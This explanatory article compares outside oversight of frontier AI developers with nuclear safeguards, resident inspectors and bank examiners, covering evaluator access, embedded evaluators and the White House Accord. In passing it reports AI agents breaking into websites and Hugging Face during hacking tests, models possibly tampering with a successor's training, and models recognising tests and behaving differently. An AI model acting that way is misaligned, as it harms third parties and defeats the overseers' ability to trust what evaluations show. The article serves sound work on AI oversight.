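# Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors as models for external oversight of frontier AI developers

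## How outsiders check frontier AI developers today

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make public claims about safety, for example that they test their models for dangerous abilities and will hold a model back if the tests go badly. Companies, researchers and legislators considering how outsiders could check such claims often point to three older professions: nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and financial auditors. No one yet has a comparable role in overseeing AI developers, though a small field of AI evaluators does some of the checking.

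Most of the claims appear in a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews under this framework, and adds that much of the industry's testing still happens inside the companies. When a developer releases a model, it often also publishes a "system card", a report that mentions the test results. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the details of how the company reached those results can be scant. An outside reader therefore gets both the claim and the summary of its evidence from the same company.

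### What a third-party evaluator does

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on these evaluators, told NPR that only a few dozen exist worldwide.

An evaluator usually tests a model by writing questions or scenarios, putting them to the model and analysing the responses. Some tests measure a model's ability in a field such as hacking or biology. Others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying or taking on tasks outside the assignment. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability can make the public version of the model decline certain requests. It can also postpone the release, make changes and test again.

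SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, examined OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 before its public release. The two organisations had agreed on five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but it then received only four. The public knows this because SecureBio published a disclosure, which NPR reported. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard for the conditions of their work, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

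A four-day test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model has none, because more time and more attempts might have revealed it. A developer would most like to cite the second, reassuring kind of result at a launch.

SecureBio's experience was typical. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to the companies having, in his view, all the bargaining power. The contracts partly support his view. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a system of AI audits, notes that developers grant access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under such contracts,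 a developer can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

### Testing a model and reviewing a company

SecureBio tested a finished model from outside. An evaluator in that position sends the model prompts and reads its responses, much as a customer would, but before customers have access. It does not normally receive the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers guard these closely because weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. Many evaluators have less access than SecureBio had. Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

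Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims by prompting its model. If the developer claims that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, an evaluator can ask it for help in a few thousand ways. Other claims can be checked only from inside the company. To confirm that a developer monitors every copy of the model its own staff use, or that only a handful of employees can reach the weights, an evaluator needs logs, access records and conversations with the people who run the systems.

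Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have broad access, including to the model's internals, records of how the company trained it and allocated computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. They argue that risk comes from how software, hardware and management work together, so an evaluator who studies one part in isolation can reach a wrong conclusion about the whole. They also stress that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

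The same proposal gives each audit an assurance level from one to four, which indicates how far readers can rely on it. At level one, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level four, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of January 2026 at level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from a larger market for audits, but their low grade for current practice is easier to believe because it applies to their own field's work.

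In 2026, attention moved from finished models to the companies that develop them, mainly because of a series of incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* recounts how AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent evaluation.

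An evaluator set out the argument for going inside in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the best-known of the incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research gives three general reasons to distrust final tests:

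- A developer uses its models internally, often long before it releases them, and some of the worst failures could happen in that period. A model might, for instance, tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. It matters whether the monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and what staff do when they see something worrying.
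- Models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise a test as a test and may behave differently because of it.

Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it was arguing for its own line of work. The point about internal use still holds, because a test just before release comes too late for harm that occurs during training. Evaluation awareness is a less direct argument for embedding evaluators. A model can still recognise a test when the evaluator works in the developer's office, but the evaluator's access may help, because it allows test results to be compared with records of how the model behaved in ordinary internal use.

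By September 2026, the term "embedded evaluator" was in use for a third-party evaluator that works inside a developer for a sustained period with access to internal systems and staff. Developers promised "employee-like access", meaning access to tools, documents and people close to what their own staff have. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the promise covered training, evaluation and deployment. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners asked for a broader remit in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier developer to admit evaluators and let them examine serious incidents, oversight and safeguards as well as the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced embedded evaluator programmes, though several researchers quoted in Boise State Public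 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider OpenAI's much narrower than its chief executive had promised.

### The rules and the White House Accord

In the United States, outside evaluation depends almost entirely on the developer's consent. NPR found no law that requires developers to submit to it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had placed requirements on developers. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order creating a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). California adopted standards and a registry for evaluators in 2026. The European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use third-party evaluators, according to NPR.

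The most prominent American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. (*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Other executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

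The document is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company is to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
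- An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and sees to it that the company remedies what they find.

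The company designs its controls, and the outside auditor assesses only whether they operate as intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the four layers do not include a report to a regulator or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

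Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. The signatories did say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Their allies and critics interpreted the Accord differently from the start. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

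The accord changed little about outside evaluation for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had already promised to admit independent evaluators. The larger shift was in the administration, whose officials, Eastland writes, had distrusted the leading evaluation groups because of their ideological leanings. The promises now have deadlines as well. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

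### Inspectors, examiners and auditors

The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" groups two different jobs, and people debating AI oversight often add "inspector" and "examiner" as if all four meant much the same thing. The four jobs differ in who employs the person and in what that person can do after finding a problem.

The term "nuclear inspector" covers two jobs. A safeguards inspector works for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, and checks that a state has not cheated by diverting nuclear material to weapons. A resident inspector works for a national regulator, has an office at a power plant, and checks whether the company operating it does so safely, without cutting corners or making mistakes.

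The loose term "bank auditor" can similarly confuse two roles, and large banks deal with both. A bank examiner is a public official who reviews a bank's soundness and risk management from the inside. A financial auditor works for a private accounting firm, which the audited company pays, and gives an opinion on that company's financial statements.

| | Whom they serve | Who employs them | What they check | What they can do |
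|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards inspector | The states that belong to the agency | The IAEA | Whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons | Count and measure material, take samples, use seals and cameras; the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council |
| Resident inspector | The public | A national nuclear regulator | Whether a power plant operates safely and within its licence | Observe work throughout the plant and report violations; the regulator can penalise the operator or order a shutdown |
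| Bank examiner | The public, depositors included | A public banking supervisor | Whether a bank is sound and manages its risks | Read internal records, question staff, rate the bank and press for corrections; the supervisor can issue binding orders |
| Financial auditor | Investors and others who rely on the accounts | A private accounting firm, paid by the audited company | Whether the financial statements are fair under accounting rules | Give a clean opinion, qualify it or refuse one; no power to order changes |

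Today's AI evaluators do not fit any of these rows. Their subject is closest to the resident inspector's, since they are concerned with accidents and misuse of a hazardous technology, and embedded evaluators also spend long periods on site. But they get access by agreement with the company, as financial auditors do, and lack the auditors' legal backing. A company listed on an American stock exchange must publish audited accounts every year, while an AI developer that dislikes its evaluator's terms can, for now, refuse the evaluator access.

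## Nuclear inspectors and the case for copying them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards in almost every country, and since 2023 people have used "an IAEA for AI" as shorthand for strong international oversight. They usually mean oversight like that of the agency's safeguards inspectors. They mention resident inspectors at power plants far less often, although an embedded evaluator's job is more like a resident inspector's.

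People want to copy nuclear inspectors and financial auditors because both have access under a treaty or a statute, while an AI evaluator needs the company's consent.

### What states agree to

The IAEA's authority comes mainly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) summarises the treaty's terms. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, parties keep the right to develop peaceful nuclear energy and to trade in equipment and knowledge for it, and all of them promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

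A state without nuclear weapons then signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. Its stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes, and to deter such diversion through a high risk of early detection.

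### From declaration to conclusion

The state has to run its own system of accounts for nuclear material, and the agency verifies what that system reports. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. The state declares what it has. Its first report lists all the nuclear material under the agreement, and later reports record each change in the stock, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened.
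2. The state hands over design information for each facility. For a new facility it does so as early as possible before nuclear material arrives, and inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The agency uses the design to divide the site into "material balance areas", zones in which it can establish what goes in, what comes out and what stays.
3. The operator takes stock of each area. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements, obtain duplicate samples and check the calibration of the instruments.
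4. The agency puts seals on containers and cameras at agreed points, so that it knows what happened between visits.
5. The agency sends the state its conclusion for each area: how much material is unaccounted for over the period, and how accurate that figure is.

The fifth step, stating the margin of error of a safeguards conclusion, is easy to overlook but worth copying. An AI evaluator who did this would publish "we found no dangerous ability" along with an estimate of how large an ability the test could have missed in the days available.

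States also get a good deal of protection, including the right to reject individual inspectors. The agency's director general proposes an official, stating the person's nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. If the state objects, then or at any later time, the agency has to propose someone else. Only repeated refusals that would impede inspections go to the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work. The procedure is simpler for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 extension. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, an inspector then counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. Even under the older rule, a state can only veto a proposed inspector, whereas an AI developer chooses its evaluator.

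Under INFCIRC/153, the agency normally gives 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may also make some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. The state can send an escort, as long as the escort does not slow the inspectors down. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, and on routine visits they may enter only the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance.

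The rules on secrets should interest AI developers, who often cite confidentiality as a reason to limit access. The agency may not share what it learns with other states or companies, apart from what its board needs to know. A state that considers a drawing especially sensitive can have inspectors read it on the state's premises, so that no copy leaves the country. It can also ask for a special zone around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself. An evaluator could examine model weights or training methods on similar terms, on the developer's premises and machines.

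INFCIRC/153 even limits how much time inspectors may spend. An ordinary reactor gets at most one sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days of one person's time. For a plant that handles plutonium, the ceiling on routine inspection is

30 × √E person-days a year,

where E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput in kilograms of plutonium, whichever is greater. A plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg could therefore receive up to 30 × √8,000, or about 2,700 person-days, a year. That is enough for seven inspectors on site every day, weekends included. A plant is not a model, so nobody should read an exact exchange rate into this, but SecureBio got four business days with Astra.

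### How much is too much to lose

The word "significant" in the objective has a numerical meaning. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which nobody can exclude the making of one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when it makes up at least 20% of the total.)

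The word "timely" also has numbers behind it:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The deadlines, counted from the moment material goes missing, are based on how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. Inspectors have longer to detect the loss of low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, than of separated plutonium, which is nearly ready for use. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the deadlines rest on the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has a secret workshop, has tested the process with dummy materials, and has built every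 other component of the weapon.

The agency does apply these deadlines. In a July 2025 letter, it cited the one-month goal and told Iran that verification of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue, according to the agency's report to its board (IAEA, 2025).

An advocate of copying safeguards can point out that both numbers helped inspectors turn a frightening, vague problem into a work schedule. The 8 kg threshold for plutonium is a convention that experts can dispute, but once the agency had adopted it, inspectors could plan how many samples to take and how often to come back. AI evaluators do not yet have equivalent numbers to plan their work around.

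### Why measuring is not enough

INFCIRC/153 calls accounting for material a safeguards measure of "fundamental importance". The calculation at its centre is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Take a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel and handles 8,000 kg a year, roughly the design capacity of the one at Rokkasho in Japan. Suppose that it starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 570 kg when it takes stock at the end. Then

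500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 570 = 30 kg.

Thirty kilograms is almost four significant quantities, enough plutonium for three bombs, but it probably wasn't stolen. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and tanks, and no instrument measures a tank of radioactive solution perfectly. If the overall measurement error is 1% of the year's throughput (a round figure chosen for this example), the standard error is 80 kg. That is the typical size of the gap that measurement alone would produce, and a gap of 30 kg is well within it.

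So how large would a theft have to be before the accounts revealed it? The inspectors first have to decide when to raise an alarm. If they are willing to accuse an honest plant wrongly 5% of the time, they set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, which is about 132 kg. (The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that such errors roughly follow.) A theft of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To catch the thief 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The two together come to about 3.3 standard errors:

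3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Small thefts are even harder to detect. If someone took 8 kg, enough for a single bomb, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing has been taken. On these figures, the annual accounts are almost useless for detecting a theft of that size.

More frequent stocktaking helps somewhat. The plant handles about 667 kg a month. With the same 1% error, the standard error falls to 6.7 kg and the smallest loss the accounts would reliably reveal falls to 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. A patient thief can also take a little each month, and if an instrument always errs in the same direction, its errors add up over the year.

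The IAEA avoids this problem by not measuring everything again. Once inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, an intact seal shows that the contents are the same as before. A camera over the only door of a storeroom can show that nobody carried anything out. These methods don't measure how much plutonium there is, but they preserve a measurement that the inspectors already trust, so the 1% error does not apply.

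Nuclear safeguards work because imprecise accounts and continuous surveillance make up for each other's weaknesses. A common objection to AI inspection, that nobody can measure a model's danger as precisely as inspectors weigh plutonium, therefore overstates what weighing achieves. An AI inspectorate could do something similar with tamper-evident logs of who used which model and who copied its weights. Inspectors could use these logs to check whether the model a company ran in April is the one an evaluator tested in March, and whether anyone switched off the monitoring in between, but not whether the model is dangerous.

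### Iraq and the right to look elsewhere

Inspectors' cameras cover only the places that inspectors have been told about. This weakness became clear in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed a safeguards agreement. For years, inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre without reporting a diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq, and the agency's teams uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had not been visiting.

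INFCIRC/153 did allow "special inspections" at other locations if the agency considered the state's information inadequate. But the agency needed some reason to ask, and it had to consult the state and get its agreement before gaining access. It routinely checked only declared material at declared places, so a state that kept those accounts in order could do as it liked elsewhere.

Governments took six years to agree on a general remedy. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) dates the start of the preparations to 1991. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American government analysis, IAEA staff worked on the proposals for four years before an agency committee agreed on a text. The Board of Governors approved this text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. According to an IAEA booklet on the reforms, the protocol's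 main aim was to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the protocol, also known as INFCIRC/540. A state that accepts it has to tell the agency far more. It must describe every building on a nuclear site and provide a map. It must also report the manufacture of certain sensitive equipment, its general plans for the next ten years, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if that research uses no nuclear material. The state must update most of this information by 15 May each year.

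Inspectors also gain "complementary access", the right to visit places outside routine inspections. They give at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection. They can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site to look for undeclared material or activities. They can also ask to take environmental samples, typically by wiping a surface with a cloth, at any other location the agency specifies. A laboratory can detect uranium particles too small to see and measure how enriched they are, so it is difficult to remove all the evidence.

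Even this wider right has limits. The agency is not allowed to check the broader declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If a declaration looks inconsistent, the agency normally lets the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. The Board of Governors must approve sampling across a wide area, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). States also have to accept the protocol separately, and some have declined.

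Iraq may be the most useful part of nuclear history for AI. An evaluator who tests only the model the developer hands over is like an inspector at Tuwaitha before 1991. Even an excellent test would miss a problem in a model the company has not mentioned, perhaps one it trained for internal use. Companies that design a system of embedded evaluators in 2026 can include from the start the equivalent of what the IAEA had to add later: a full list of models and large training runs, and a right to look for anything missing from it.

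The speed of the repair is less encouraging. Six years passed between the discovery and the new model agreement, and each state then had to bring its own protocol into force. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become outdated within weeks. An AI regime that took as long as the IAEA to fix its failures would be using inspection methods designed for obsolete systems.

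### What the agency does in a year

The IAEA reported that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days on this work in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These figures imply an average of about 11 days per location, though a plutonium plant gets far more and a hospital store far less. The agency does this with a few hundred inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of about €150 million a year, which is small compared with what frontier AI developers spend on computing.

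Most safeguards work is still routine checking of declared material, and short-notice visits are a small part of it. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* lists 183 complementary accesses among that year's 3,011 verifications, or about 6%.

The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength accordingly. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). For 75 of them, the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The IAEA (2025) also stopped drawing conclusions for states that still hold an outdated exemption for small quantities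 of material, since it cannot verify enough there.

The IAEA publicly reports that it has not yet reached a conclusion about dozens of its member states. This is valuable, and resembles the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits. The broader conclusion is still a judgement and can come late. The IAEA concluded only in 2025 that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

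### Resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American commercial reactors, stations resident inspectors at every operating plant, typically two to a site, whereas safeguards inspectors make visits. The NRC started the resident programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

The operator must provide the resident inspectors' office rent-free. A resident inspector walks through the plant, watches tests and repairs, sits in on meetings, and reads the reports that staff file when something goes wrong. NRC specialists visit to cover subjects such as cybersecurity or radiation protection. Residents learn things that a visitor would struggle to learn in a week, such as which pump keeps failing and which manager doesn't like to hear about problems.

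Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have access much like what AI developers have promised to embedded evaluators. An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires operators to give them immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once the inspectors have identified themselves and complied with the plant's security and radiation rules. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is on the way, unless the inspector asks them to. Nuclear operators had already been legally required to give this kind of access for decades when Anthropic and OpenAI began to promise "employee-like access" in 2026.

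The difference is that nuclear inspection is binding. A nuclear operator pays fees that cover inspection, but the NRC sets those fees, picks the inspectors and decides what they inspect. It also publishes its inspection reports, so the operator cannot withhold an unflattering one. To keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect, the NRC limits them to seven years at one site.

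Inspectors stationed on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant. The signs included rust and boric acid deposits that kept clogging filters, but neither the operator nor the NRC drew the right conclusion in time. Evaluators embedded at an AI company could similarly have full access to logs that contain evidence of a problem and fail to recognise it, particularly if nobody has seen that kind of failure before.

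A nuclear resident inspector can also check the plant against its licence. Each reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set out, for instance, how long a backup system may be out of service before the operator has to shut the reactor down. No American AI developer has such a licence, so a resident inspector there would often have only the company's own safety framework to check against. Nuclear oversight may itself become lighter, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors and reduce burdens that he considered unnecessary.

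### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal came from Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the AI developer OpenAI. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted it to concentrate on risks to human survival and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

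They also proposed that companies first adopt parts of the future agency's rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into law. The White House Accord, which Brockman signed for OpenAI three years later, fits the first step. However, the accord's external auditor reports to the company's own board, which is very different from an international authority with powers of inspection.

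In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied how states had checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement and whether they could do the same for AI systems that need thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that they could, provided they prepared enough to reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control had already managed. The preparation is demanding. States would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing the secrets on them. They would also need to build an incomplete inspection system early, with the powers to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted to. The IAEA's experience in Iraq supports the second recommendation, since the agency could expand its work after 1991 because it already had inspectors, laboratories and agreements.

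In 2025, Baker and colleagues followed this up with *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report that describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses large numbers of AI chips. Some rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them. Others rely on people, such as whistleblowers with protected channels for reporting. As with seals and accounts at a plutonium plant, a cheat would have to defeat several overlapping checks at once.

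The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at the institute proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and halt certain research. Its inspectors would check that nobody is building powerful systems, whereas inspectors under the OpenAI founders' plan would check that such systems meet safety standards. The institute's proposal is closer to what the IAEA does, since the agency looks for a forbidden activity rather than grading the safety of a permitted one, but it is much harder to get governments to accept.

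Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, but news accounts do not report either of them renewing the comparison. The closest reported reference to the IAEA was Altman's remark that rival countries had come together before in the face of a powerful new technology, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei asked for several things that such an agency might do: common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He wanted the tests to cover misuse and loss of control, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports.

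The American government rejected the institution before anyone at the session had formally proposed it. The day before the session, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. At the council, his adviser Michael Kratsios urged countries to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing good practice.

### The bargain that AI lacks

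Specialists in nuclear policy were among the first to doubt the analogy. In June 2023, Ian Stewart set out his reservations in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Later that month, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House published *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The case against the model is partly technical, because software is harder to count than plutonium, and partly institutional. The institutional objections would remain even if someone solved the technical problem.

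IAEA inspections rest on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. It is unclear what a country would receive for opening its AI laboratories. The bargain also relied on a distinction between peaceful and military use, so inspectors could check whether states had diverted material to military use. Frontier models don't fit such a distinction, because the same system can help a company fix its software and help an attacker break into it.

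The nuclear-weapon states are the harder part of the problem because their obligations are much lighter. Under the Additional Protocol's foreword, each of them chooses which measures it will accept. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 covered only material in "selected facilities" in those five countries, and that the IAEA allowed that some of it had been withdrawn from safeguards under the agreements.

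The U.S. Code also requires the US government to give the owner or operator of an American site written notice before inspectors can use complementary access there. The owner may then withhold consent, a right the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations expressly preserves, in which case the government would need a warrant to proceed.

The United States and China dominate AI development, and both are among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. An exact copy of the IAEA would therefore inspect Germany and Brazil thoroughly, but it would inspect OpenAI and its Chinese competitors only where the US and Chinese governments invited it to.

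One good reply from defenders of the model is that nuclear-weapon states have accepted intrusive inspection when it was mutual. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Magna, Utah. For 13 years they monitored what left the gates. The two sides agreed to this because neither trusted the other. If the United States and China ever limit AI development, this treaty is a better precedent than the IAEA's agreements with non-nuclear states. It also shows that mutual inspection lasts only as long as both governments want it. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in 2026.

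Voluntary inspection has also been more useful than it sounds. No treaty obliged the United States to accept an Additional Protocol, but it signed one partly to show other countries that doing so would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. Many were then quicker to accept the protocol. A leading AI country that opened its developers to inspection could similarly remove an excuse other countries use for refusing it.

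Diplomats had to invent the nuclear bargain, and they could offer something different for AI. They could offer access to advanced chips or to the most capable models, which many countries want and few can make. This is a reason to think a deal is possible, but the American government opposes any global regulator, and nobody is close to a deal.

The most practical reply is that the objection applies only to safeguards inspectors, because resident inspectors need no agreement between states. Congress could pass a law placing public inspectors inside American AI developers, as it authorised the NRC to inspect reactors. These inspectors could not reassure Americans about Chinese developers, whose laboratories they could not enter, or reassure the Chinese about American developers. They would still be useful preparation for an international system. IAEA inspectors verify a state's own accounts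 and measurements, and a country that keeps no such accounts of its AI developers would have little to show international inspectors.

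## Bank examiners and the case for copying them

A resident inspector can check what happens at a nuclear plant against the plant's licence. Bank examiners often have a less definite standard to apply, because much of their job is to judge whether a bank's managers understand the risks they are taking. American law gives them very broad powers. Dario Amodei cited banking as the precedent when he promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.

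### The right to see everything

Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which include most of the largest. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks.

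The OCC's examiners get their main power from 12 U.S.C. 481, which lets them make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. They don't need a warrant or prior suspicion. Under 12 U.S.C. 1821, a bank's refusal to submit its records for inspection is one of the grounds on which the government can take it over.

Another provision, 12 U.S.C. 1820(d), requires a full on-site examination of each bank at least once every 12 months. The interval can extend to 18 months for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets if it is well capitalised, well managed and under no formal order.

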